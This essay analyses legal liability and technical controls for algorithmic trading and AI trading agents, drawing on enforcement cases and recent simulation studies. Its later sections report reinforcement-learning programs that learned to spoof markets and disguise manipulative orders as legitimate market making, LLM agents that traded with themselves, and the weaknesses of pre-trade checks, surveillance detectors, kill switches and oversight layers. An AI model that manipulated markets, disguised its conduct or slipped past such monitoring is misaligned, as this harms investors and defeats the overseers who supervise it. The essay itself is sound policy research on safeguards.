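Even when nobody can reverse a trade, the law can make someone pay for the harm, and that threat may prevent later accidents. Yadav (2016) argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that automated trading has weakened the threat so much that markets need other protection.

### Yadav's argument

Yadav first explains why trading programs make errors. A program that trades in microseconds cannot wait for a person to approve each order, so its designers have to guess how the market will behave and write those guesses into the code. Some guesses will be wrong however careful the designers are. A simpler program would make fewer mistakes but earn less.

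Yadav also argues that small errors spread. Prices on different exchanges move together, many programs react to news in similar ways, and fast traders can leave the market cheaply when conditions worsen. A firm can therefore cause losses far larger than it could plan for or pay. On this basis, she criticizes all three usual legal standards.

Fraud and manipulation cases require proof of what the trader intended. Familiar schemes are now easier to prove, because code and order records preserve the plan. But a program written for a lawful purpose may still flood an exchange with orders and cancel nearly all of them, because that is the cheapest way to get a good price. In 2014 Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, came under scrutiny for bursts of 10,000 orders a second, none of which traded. The firm said it had sent them in error, and regulators accepted this explanation.

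Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing, even if its mistake causes others huge losses. Regulators could require much more care, but so many ordinary errors would then count as breaches that regulators could pursue only a few.

In discussing strict liability, Yadav compares a toy maker with a trading firm. The toy maker may expect 5 percent of its toys to be defective and can set money aside for claims, but the trading firm cannot estimate the cost of an unprecedented error. She asks why the firm would not "go for broke" if even a minor mistake could bankrupt it.

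### How well the premises hold

The enforcement record only partly supports the claim that firms cannot avoid error. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a simple double-check of the new software could have prevented Knight's failure. At Citigroup in 2022, a hard limit on the whole basket would have stopped the mistaken order. Neither precaution required predicting the market. But regulators tend to bring cases where they can point to a missing safeguard, so their files contain little evidence about accidents at careful firms. The flash crash of 2010, in which most programs did what their designers reasonably intended, fits Yadav's account much better than these two cases do.

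A firm can also limit the size of an error it has not foreseen, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so by capping its positions or trading less. Liability fails in the way Yadav describes, with firms choosing to "go for broke", only if caution does little to lower the risk of ruin. Suppose a firm with £100m to lose can run a simple program that earns £6m a year or a complex one that earns £9m. If each has a 5 percent yearly chance of bankrupting the firm, the expected loss is £5m either way, and the firm picks the complex program. If the simple program's chance is only 1 percent, it earns £5m after expected losses, against £4m for the complex one, and the firm picks the simple program.

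Firms can plausibly cause more harm than they can pay for, but Yadav does not estimate how often they do. Knight nearly went bankrupt but honoured the trades that exchanges let stand. Most of the other firms in the best-known cases were large banks that could easily pay their fines. This premise is strongest for a market-wide crash, whose losses no single firm could cover.

Yadav's point about evidence is well supported. The SEC needed more than 14 months to establish its case against Knight, although it was obvious which firm had sent the orders, and it reportedly succeeded only after a whistleblower came forward. The records are also enormous. The data firm Nanex processed more than a trillion bytes of American market data for one day in August 2011, about four times its figure for 2010. A firm that understands its own code better than the investigators do can also offer them information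 in return for a lesser charge.

Dividing the blame among firms is even harder. When Goldman Sachs sent mistaken options orders in 2013, other firms kept trading with it, even though volume was by some estimates hundreds of times its normal level. If the law punished firms for trading on someone else's obvious mistake, they would program their systems to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, reducing liquidity when it was most needed.

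### Making exchanges pay

Yadav's main remedy is to make exchanges cover the part of a loss that the responsible trader cannot pay, even if the exchange took reasonable care. Exchanges see orders before any public regulator does and can halt trading, but they have reason to hesitate because they earn fees from the firms they supervise and a halt may damage their reputation. Yadav also proposes that exchanges pay into a shared "market disruption fund", which would compensate victims and then recover what it could from the traders at fault. Because one exchange's lapse would cost all of them, each would have a reason to press the others to be careful.

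In the Mizuho case, the Tokyo exchange had to pay only for deliberate acts or gross negligence. Strict liability would have made waiting look more expensive. But an exchange that pays for every failure it misses, and not for needless halts, will probably stop trading too often. An exchange also cannot see what a firm is doing on other exchanges. Yadav accepts that exchanges would charge higher fees to cover the risk and that investors would probably pay part of them.

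She also suggests slowing trading down, either by matching orders in periodic batches or by limiting speed at risky moments, such as just before a major economic announcement. One paper she cites puts the best interval between trades at 0.2 to 0.9 seconds. A delay that long might interrupt a chain reaction among programs, but it would have helped little at Knight, where staff took 45 minutes to stop the router.

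### What the penalties punished

| Case | Harm | Payment | Delay after the harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2005 | Mizuho could not cancel a mistaken order and lost about ¥40.7bn | About ¥12.8bn in damages and interest | Nearly 10 years | Harm caused by failing to halt trading |
| Navinder Sarao, 2010 | Deceptive orders distorted the E-mini's price | $25.7m penalty and $12.9m of gains | 6½ years | Deliberate manipulation |
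| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460m lost by Knight; sharp price moves in dozens of stocks | $12m | 14 months | Missing safeguards |
| Merrill Lynch, 2012–14 | At least 15 market disruptions | $12.5m | 2 to 4 years | Limits set too high |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | About 1.5m options contracts traded by mistake | $7m | 22 months | Weak or missing safeguards |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $1.4bn of mistaken sales; $48m lost by Citigroup | £61.6m | 2 years | Weak or missing safeguards |

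Only the Tokyo court based the payment on the victim's loss. In the last four cases, an accident drew attention to the firm, but the offence was running inadequate controls.

Goldman's accident began when a software error turned conditional orders into live ones, all priced at $1. According to the SEC (2015), the bank sent about 16,000 of them in less than an hour. Its price checks allowed an unreasonably wide range before the market opened, and an employee had lifted several blocks meant to stop the bank from sending too many messages. The SEC also penalised Goldman for calculating its use of capital only every 30 minutes and having no automatic way to stop orders if it exceeded its limit, although this weakness had nothing to do with the accident.

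The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) explains that Merrill Lynch's limits on its orders were too high to work. InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes* (2016) reports that two companies' shares fell by 99 percent and that Google's fell by almost 3 percent in less than a second. The $12.5 million fine came to at most about $830,000 for each disruption.

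### The fine compared with the loss

Knight's $12m penalty was about what the firm lost in 70 seconds of faulty trading. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such a failure from 2 percent to 1 percent would have saved the firm $4.6m a year in expected trading losses and $0.12m in expected fines. By this measure, about 97 percent of the financial incentive to adopt the safeguard came from avoiding trading losses.

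A fine makes up more of a firm's incentive to prevent errors when other people bear the loss. Exchanges cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's mistaken trades, for example, which spared the bank much of the cost and left its trading partners with a loss.

A fine also deters more if regulators impose it without waiting for an accident. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance each year of finding Knight's missing safeguard, fixing it would have saved the firm an expected $1.2m a year from the same $12m penalty, ten times as much as before. Regulators do sometimes penalise deficient controls without waiting for an accident. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes pre-trade controls that were deficient from November 2021 to April 2026, including a limit on order size that was too high. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges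 for Market-Access Control Failures*, apparently about the same case, adds that the firm had no system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, a weakness Citigroup also had. Those gaps lasted more than four years, so the yearly chance of being caught may be low.

Enforcement may be falling in the United States. GRIP's *Enforcement Watch* (2026) reports that the SEC has signalled a shift towards cases based on actual harm and individual wrongdoers. FINRA brought more than 1,300 actions against brokers in 2015 and fewer than a third as many in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. At CME, notices about disruptive trading fell sharply in 2025, according to Traders Magazine's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* (2026). Fewer cases could mean better behaviour, but a regulator that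 acts only on actual harm gives up fines for conduct that has not caused harm, which add most to a firm's existing incentives.

Large losses and fines have not reliably led firms to fix their controls. Knight made only a narrow fix after its smaller accident in 2011. Goldman's accident came a year after Knight's router failed, and Merrill's disruptions continued for months after the SEC fined Knight. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA was still warning banks about failures in algorithmic trading controls that had led to unintended positions. However, this record cannot measure deterrence, because nobody can count the accidents that Knight's example prevented.

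### Manipulation that nobody chose

Liability for manipulation usually depends on what a person meant to do. Courts already find intent hard to determine when trades look legitimate. Heavy trading just before the close, for instance, may be an attempt to move the closing price or an ordinary way to adjust a position. Yadav writes that American courts disagree about what proof they need, and she reads one of them as requiring manipulation to be the trader's only purpose.

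Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. A program tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Suppose the reward is profit, and the program happens to place a large sell order just above the market price before buying. Other traders take the order as a sign of heavy supply and lower their prices, so the program buys more cheaply and then cancels the sell order. Training reinforces this sequence because it was profitable. After enough repetition, the program does what a spoofer does, although its designer specified only profit as the goal and wrote no instructions to deceive.

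In simulations, trading programs have learned to manipulate markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes one simulation in which a program given the task of maximising profit learned to spoof. In another, a program that generated orders learned both to spoof and to make its orders look like legitimate market making. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that a profit-maximising program learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other contracts use as a reference. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) tests a simulated trader that writes social media posts with a language model, and warns that real programs could use such posts to raise a share's price, by accident or by design.

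Real markets may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) finds that estimation errors can severely reduce opportunities for manipulation. A program learning from live trading would also lose money on its failed experiments. The simulations show that manipulative strategies can emerge without anyone choosing them, but not how often they would persist in practice.

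Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, a University of Hamburg law dissertation, distinguishes four situations. The AI system may be the victim of someone else's manipulation, it may cause unintended disruption of a familiar kind, a person may misuse it deliberately, or it may manipulate the market on its own. In the first three, there is someone to pursue under existing law: the deceiver, the careless firm or the person misusing the system. In the fourth, a prosecutor may find that nobody had the required intent.

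Azzutti proposes defining manipulation by the harm it does and combining criminal with administrative liability. But honest trades can do the same harm. The fund company that sold 75,000 E-minis in 2010 did so only to hedge, and it moved the price far more than most spoofers do. A narrower test would be whether the cancelled orders could have earned anything without misleading others. A market maker's cancelled quotes would usually pass this test, because the firm was willing to trade at those prices when it posted them. Sarao's orders would not, because they were useful to him only if other traders reacted to them.

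Existing legal ideas could also fill the gap. One is recklessness, which means knowingly running a serious risk. As more simulations show the danger, a firm that releases a profit-seeking program without testing it for spoofing will find it harder to plead ignorance. Recklessness would work better against a firm that ignored a warning than against one whose program found a new form of manipulation. Yadav also notes that American law is unclear on whether recklessness is enough for liability under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

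If firms have a duty to supervise their programs, regulators do not have to decide whether a program had "intent". In 2014 the SEC fined Morgan Stanley $4m under the Market Access Rule for failing to control a rogue trader, who traded about $525m of securities in one day, more than $300m over the daily limit. The SEC did not have to show that the bank wanted to deceive anyone. A regulator could similarly penalise a firm for failing to monitor a learning program. However, a firm with reasonable monitoring might keep the profits from manipulation it had missed.

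Strict liability would close that gap. Yadav describes a version already in American futures law, which makes it unlawful to send orders that cause an untrue price, whatever the sender intended. Applied broadly, this rule could make almost any large order unlawful. A milder version would require a firm to give up the gains from a manipulative pattern whether or not anyone intended it, and would reserve fines for carelessness and prison for deliberate deceit. Recovering the gains alone would not deter a firm that expects to escape detection. If regulators caught half of such schemes, the firm would still keep half of the profit on average.

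### Duties on senior managers

Personal liability could help when a fine on the firm has little effect. A manager cannot pay for a £500m loss either, but a ban from the industry works even if the manager has few assets. A personal duty also makes clear who must decide, which was unclear at some of the trading firms the FCA reviewed in 2025.

In March 2012, less than five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the Market Access Rule requires. It stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC called this an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements beforehand, and all believed the firm was complying.

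Knight's chief executive relied on poor information when he signed the certificate. The firm's first review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and it did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff were still adding important systems to the written description of the controls when he signed, and he knew that revisions were pending. The signature therefore added paperwork without making anyone examine the router, which was the component that failed. The SEC treated the defective certificate as a violation by the firm and brought the order against the firm alone.

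British law puts more weight on the individual. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators can penalise an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. Such a duty is most useful if it covers specific decisions, such as approving the hard limits or authorising staff to disconnect a system, because a manager can be expected to know whether those decisions have been made, but not whether eight servers all have the right software.

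### When liability is enough

Liability can apply to dangers that nobody listed in advance. No rule-maker would have thought to ban the reuse of an old software flag, but the SEC could still penalise Knight because its controls were not "reasonably designed". British regulators likewise penalised Citigroup for lacking a limit that no rule mentioned.

Liability also covers conduct that pre-trade checks cannot recognise. Sarao's orders were large but valid, and they were unlawful because he planned to cancel them. An investigator can look for evidence of such a plan by comparing thousands of orders over several months and reading the program and the trader's messages, while a pre-trade check has only microseconds to judge one order.

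Compensation is a weaker argument for liability. Mizuho's award came late and covered only part of its loss, and Yadav reports that very few investors sue over market manipulation. Fines punish the firm but don't necessarily compensate its victims. The SEC found that Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones, but the agency's order gave a figure only for Knight's own loss.

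The trading record suggests that liability can be enough on its own if four conditions hold:

- Records identify one responsible party.
- That party can pay for the harm, or already bears most of it.
- Money can repair the damage.
- Someone weighs the likely penalty before acting, and expects to be caught.

Deliberate manipulation by a solvent firm comes closest to meeting all four, if regulators watch for it. Even then, delay is a serious weakness. In October 2014 the SEC settled a case against Athena Capital Research over trading that had ended in December 2009. It was the SEC's first case against an algorithmic trading firm under its main anti-fraud rule.

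A runaway program at a large bank can meet the first three conditions, but nobody weighs penalties while it runs. The threat of penalties has to influence the firm earlier, when it decides whether to build a way to stop the program, and firms have often neglected that decision until after an accident. A chain reaction among several firms' programs usually fails the first condition as well.

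## AI agents as traders: do the existing controls hold?

Most of the trading programs behind past failures followed rules that people had written, so investigators could read the code afterwards. An AI agent has no such rules for its decisions. It sends prices, news and a record of its own trades to a language model, which replies with an order. The order goes through a broker to an exchange and meets the same checks as any other. But those checks were designed mainly to catch typing errors and faulty code, and an agent can also lose money by acting on a false story.

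### Who lets agents trade

British financial firms use agents widely but seldom let them act alone. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, drew responses from 196 firms, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
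|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms surveyed is about two firms. No more than 9 percent used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments, or expected to within the next year. The survey is small and self-reported, but other evidence is consistent with it. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reported in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

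Some brokers' customers have gone further. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from Robinhood, an American broker for ordinary investors, of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. A survey of British firms' own systems would miss these accounts. The figure does not show how much money the agents control, and the average account may be small. Still, these customers may give their agents more freedom to trade than firms do and be less able to test them.

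### Testing the checks around one agent

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated exchange to test how well pre-trade checks and later surveillance work on such agents. They ran 1,680 sessions of 12 simulated minutes each, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute the model saw the order book, its open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, then replied with new orders.

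The agent had one of two lawful tasks, either to buy 40 lots (a lot is a fixed trading quantity) as cheaply as possible or to act as a market maker while holding no more than 30 lots. The researchers varied the checks on its orders and, in some sessions, added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct to its instructions.

Neither model triggered a conduct alert on the buying task. In market making, every alert occurred because the agent traded with itself when a new order matched one of its own waiting quotes. Such trades can make a market look busier than it is. With no checks and no reminder, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. The reminder reduced that to 2 of 30, and the pre-trade checks to zero.

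The checks were bound to succeed by this measure, because they rejected any order that would trade with the agent's own quotes. Nandi and colleagues therefore warn that a record with no alerts does not show that an agent complies with the rules. Sonnet also completed about 15 percent less two-sided trading with the checks in place. Most of its 89 rejected orders had broken a limit on how many price levels it could quote at once, and only 9 were rejected because of the cap on its total waiting orders. A broker could probably loosen the first limit and keep the second.

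The reminder, a single added sentence, was a much less dependable control, and it affected two models from the same company differently. It improved Sonnet's conduct without detectably reducing its trading. Haiku, which had seldom traded with itself even without the reminder, completed fewer trades with it and showed no detectable improvement in conduct. Haiku also produced more replies that the simulator could not read. These appeared in 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of the 360 without it.

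The simulator treated an unreadable reply as a decision to do nothing. In a real market, this could leave a market maker's old quotes exposed while prices moved. Cancelling quotes on disconnection would not help, since the agent would still be connected. A broker or firm could limit this risk by cancelling an agent's quotes whenever the agent fails to give a valid reply in time.

Surveillance after the event did less well than the checks. Nandi and colleagues used search programs to look for manipulative trading that the surveillance rules would miss, and found some. A detector trained on data caught all 2,400 examples tested, but it also flagged 15 percent of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. If that false-alarm rate applied to every firm and 10 sessions in 10,000 were manipulative, the detector would raise about 1,500 false alarms to find those 10. Staff would have good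 reason to ignore it, as Citigroup's trader ignored the pop-up warnings. When asked to design the manipulation itself, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. That is encouraging, but the test covered one model and one prompt, and someone it refuses can still use another tool.

### Stops that do not wait for the model

A language model may need many seconds to reply, but an ordinary program can cancel orders in a fraction of a second. An agent that stops trading only on its model's instruction will keep losing money while it waits for the reply.

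Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs came with code, but none of it enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that closes a position after a set loss) outside the model. Four of the seven also lacked a component that their papers or documentation described, such as a separate agent for managing risk.

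These are academic designs, and none of the released code could send an order to a market. Anyone who used it for real trading would have to connect it to a broker, whose pre-trade checks would apply. But those checks protect the broker and the market better than they protect the customer. An agent could sell everything its owner has at a bad price without breaking any limit on credit or order size. The review's detailed ratings are also partly a matter of judgment, since a parallel assessment by a language model disagreed with the human experts on 53 percent of them.

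To see what harm the missing safeguards might allow, Wang and Saxena gave three models a holding of shares and a fake news headline. All three sold the entire holding. They did the same when shown the false press release that cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions in the same way. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate test without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent.

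The five-minute pause in limit up-limit down did not start in any of 300 simulated runs with a fake headline. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Selling this fast can end before the 15 seconds needed to trigger the real pause. The price bands would still block the most extreme trades, so the simulation is stronger evidence against relying on the pause than against limit up-limit down as a whole.

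Two controls outside the model, an automatic freeze on orders and a hard limit on losses, removed both effects. A loss limit that blocks further orders takes a seller out of a falling market, but one that sells the agent's holding adds a seller. Many limits of the second kind at similar prices could produce the chain of stop orders that CME's five-second pause is meant to interrupt. The figure of 400 agents cannot be compared with Robinhood's 150,000 accounts, because the effect depends on how much each agent trades and on how many other buyers there are.

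### Imitation and agreement

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models generally copied the crowd less than people did and relied more on their private information. But they could be led to herd, for instance by explicit instructions to maximise profit. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles.

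Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied a different problem, which is that agents may act alike without copying anyone. They divide each agent's trading into two parts. The corrective part pushes the price towards the share's true value, and the rest responds to other things, such as a recent trend or the tone of the news. If the second part differs randomly from agent to agent, it cancels out in a large market. If the agents share it, some of it remains however many there are:

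*variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²*.

Here *σ²* is the variance of one agent's non-corrective trading, *N* is the number of agents, and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues tested seven models in 64 market situations and estimated *σ²* at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Put into the formula, those estimates give:

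| Number of models | Variance if they were independent | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

A hundred such models provide about as much diversity as two independent ones. Pairs of more capable models also behaved more alike, and a pair's average capability explained roughly half of the variation in similarity. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. If that is right, requiring trading firms to use different suppliers would reduce the danger less than one might hope. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the estimates are less certain than they would be with 21 independent observations.

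Whether this similarity does harm depends on what the agents read. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which a share's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. In another version, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. An agent that lowers a value of 120 by a quarter, to 90, will sell at a price of 100, even though the share is worth 120. With these comments, a market made up entirely of language-model agents had an average pricing error five to seven times the baseline.

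These simulations used one model at a time, so the agents were alike by design. They show what shared misinformation can do, but they do not directly test whether it would harm a market of more capable models more. The conclusion that it would combines two separate results, one finding that more capable models act more alike and the other that acting alike is dangerous when the information is wrong. The comments were also unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value, which is more extreme than most real news.

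The two papers' findings are compatible because they gave the agents different information. Suppose 100 agents each have a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and each trusts its own. If the signals are independent, a majority of the agents will almost never be wrong. If all 100 read the same signal, they will all be wrong together 30 percent of the time. Hansen and Lee found that language models rely on their own information, which makes a market more stable when the signals are independent but gives no protection when the agents share one signal. A regulator that tested only for imitation could therefore approve a group of agents that would all sell on the same false headline.

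Wang and Saxena also cite evidence less favourable than Hansen and Lee's, including a survey that describes trading agents as inheriting and amplifying herding. Another study they cite found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The experiments differ in their models, instructions and information, so none shows how often agents agree in general. Most of these experiments leave out differences in deadlines, debts and customers, which also make real traders disagree.

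### The Bank of England's position

British officials have become more worried about agents, although they still regard the present risk as limited. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The first statement described current use and the second described what wider use could lead to, so the two are consistent.

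Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), and pointed to its scenario analysis and its work on herding. Part of that work is Project Logos, in which the Bank, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank observe agents acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market, to learn which design features lead them to herd. The project was still under way in late November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

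Breeden (2026) argued in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". The trading record supports her. A person who must approve hundreds of orders a day will probably approve most of them by habit, and examining each one properly would remove much of the reason for using an agent. Approval can still work for rare decisions, such as raising an agent's limits or restarting it after a stop.

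Breeden also asked, as a question for research, whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A stop that applied only to agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents. It could also remove buyers as well as sellers, since some agents may be market makers. A halt for everyone would not require exchanges to identify agents' orders, and exchanges already have one, but its thresholds are based on a whole index, so a crash in one company's shares would not trigger it.

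The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the interactions among them. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). In June, Democrats on a House of Representatives committee had sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by trading agents.

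### Which controls carry over

| Control | Does it work for agents? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, order size and exposure | Yes | The agent must not be able to alter them. |
| Kill switch | Yes, if it works without the model | A separate program should trigger it. |
| Testing before release | Only partly | Firms must also test after changes to the model or its instructions. |
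| Human approval of each order | Only at low volumes | People should approve limits and restarts instead. |
| Trading pauses | Only partly | A pause must last long enough for someone to correct false news. |
| Cancelling trades | Yes, for extreme prices | It offers no remedy for a sale on false news at a price inside the bands. |
| Liability | Only partly | Records must show whose agent acted and with what authority. |

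Pre-trade limits carry over best because a computer can reject an oversized order without knowing why anyone sent it. The Market Access Rule already requires brokers to keep customers from controlling these checks, and a customer's agent should have no more access to them than the customer does. The checks don't catch large sales made up of small orders from many customers. If 150,000 agents each sold $2,000 of the same share, they would sell $300 million in total without any customer coming near a limit. A broker could add up the orders from all accounts that use agents and slow them down if too many went in the same direction at once. Brokers would have to set that threshold carefully, because on some days the agents will have a good reason to sell.

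The testing requirement carries over less well to AI agents. RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm before releasing it or changing it substantially, which assumes that the firm knows when the algorithm has changed. Many firms rent their models. In the British survey, other companies supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, and only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, according to the Chinese summary. If a supplier updates its model, an agent may behave differently even though the trading firm has not changed its own code. A cautious firm would treat every such update, and every change to the agent's instructions, as substantial. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers as well as financial firms, which makes sense if the provider is the first to know about a change.

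Agents that share a model and a news feed may still share the same opinion after a trading pause, so the pause helps only if other traders step in or the agents receive better information. During the Emulex hoax, the company's shares fell for 16 minutes, and a five-minute pause might have ended before anyone exposed the hoax. Wang and Saxena recommend that agents check a story against more than one source before trading on it. This would reduce the number of hoaxes that trigger a pause, though several news sites repeating one false report do not count as separate sources.

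Liability is harder to assign when a customer's agent uses one company's model and another company's brokerage. The Financial Policy Committee regards accountability and compensation for such transactions as unresolved, according to Business Quarter. Firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. Existing European records identify the algorithm and the client behind an order, but not necessarily the permission the client gave. Investigators would also need the agent's instructions, the news it received and the model's replies. A firm that has not saved the replies cannot reliably recreate them, because the same model may answer the same question differently.

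## Rules for AI agents outside markets

An AI agent that trades shares must send its orders through a broker and an exchange, either of which can reject them. An agent that answers email, shops or maintains a company's software acts through the accounts and passwords its user has given it, often with nobody in between. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made the comparison in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 article in The Atlantic that begins with the flash crash of 2010. He wanted a label identifying agents' internet traffic and a standard way for agents to wind down, so that they do not keep acting after their owners forget them. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024) discusses how to achieve this kind of control.

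Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose a longer list of such systems in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare most safety research, which tries to change the agent itself, to training drivers. Their proposals work from outside the agent, like traffic lights and speed cameras.

### Five things that markets have

Every order for a listed share passes through a gateway. A company can build something similar for its own agents, because their actions go through software that it controls. Chan and colleagues call this an oversight layer, with a monitor that detects when someone should intervene and an interface through which a person or a trusted program can reject the action. They also suggest that websites open a separate entrance for agents, called an agent channel. If a malicious message began spreading from one agent to another, the website could close the channel and keep serving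 people. But agents are learning to use ordinary websites, so they may soon have little reason to use the channel unless it is faster or has looser limits. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can also leave out the oversight layer. A gateway is therefore practical for a well-run company, but much less so against a careless or malicious user.

A trading order has a standard format, with a price and a quantity that a computer can compare with a limit. Payments and database commands are almost as regular. Messages are harder to check because they are free text, and no field in an email shows whether its contents are true. Chan and colleagues describe protocols in which two agents agree in ordinary language on a structured format and use it from then on. This would help with routine transactions. The only automatic check that can judge the meaning of free text is another AI model,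 which makes its own mistakes and costs money each time it runs.

On 6 May 2010, everyone could see from falling prices that something was wrong, although nobody yet knew what. An agent that copies confidential files may produce no visible change at all. The simplest substitute for a price signal is to track totals, such as messages sent, money spent or records deleted. Totals can reveal a flood of actions but not a single bad one. Chan and colleagues would add an incident-reporting system open to both agents and people, because the company running an agent often cannot see the damage the agent does elsewhere. The system's operators would have to filter out false reports, which agents can make convincing. Even true reports usually arrive after the harm, so they are a slower signal than prices.

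An exchange can identify the member firm that sent each order, but a website may have only an internet address, which several people can share and may change from day to day. Zittrain's label would show that an agent was acting, but not necessarily for whom. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a legally responsible person or company, on the model of car registration, where everyone can read a number plate but only authorised parties can look up the owner. An identifier could also connect an agent with the sub-agents it creates, so that splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces would not hide its origin. The system would reduce privacy and put whistleblowers at risk, and thieves could steal identifiers. Dishonest operators would omit the label, so websites would still need to recognise unlabelled agents.

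The power to cancel is the hardest to copy, because an exchange has it only through arrangements that its members accepted beforehand. Banks can reverse some fraudulent payments, and software can restore a computer to a saved state, but nobody can undo a physical injury or the disclosure of a secret. Chan and colleagues also warn that users will watch their agents less closely if someone else pays to reverse the mistakes. They suggest charging users a premium or a share of the cost. Merchants, meanwhile, cannot predict demand if customers' agents may undo orders at any time. Market makers had a similar problem in 2010, when they could not tell which trades exchanges would cancel.

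A company can start with oversight layers and reversal, which are useful immediately even if few others adopt them. An identifier is of little use until other organisations recognise it. Zittrain's wind-down could also begin inside one company, as a limit on how long an agent may run or how many actions it may take, much like RTS 6's cap on repeated runs of a trading strategy.

### Four actions compared

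The right controls depend on what the agent is about to do. The five questions for a fast system are whether harm can happen faster than people can react, whether anyone can undo it, whether victims can find the responsible party, whether that party can pay, and whether a rule-maker can specify a safe limit in advance.

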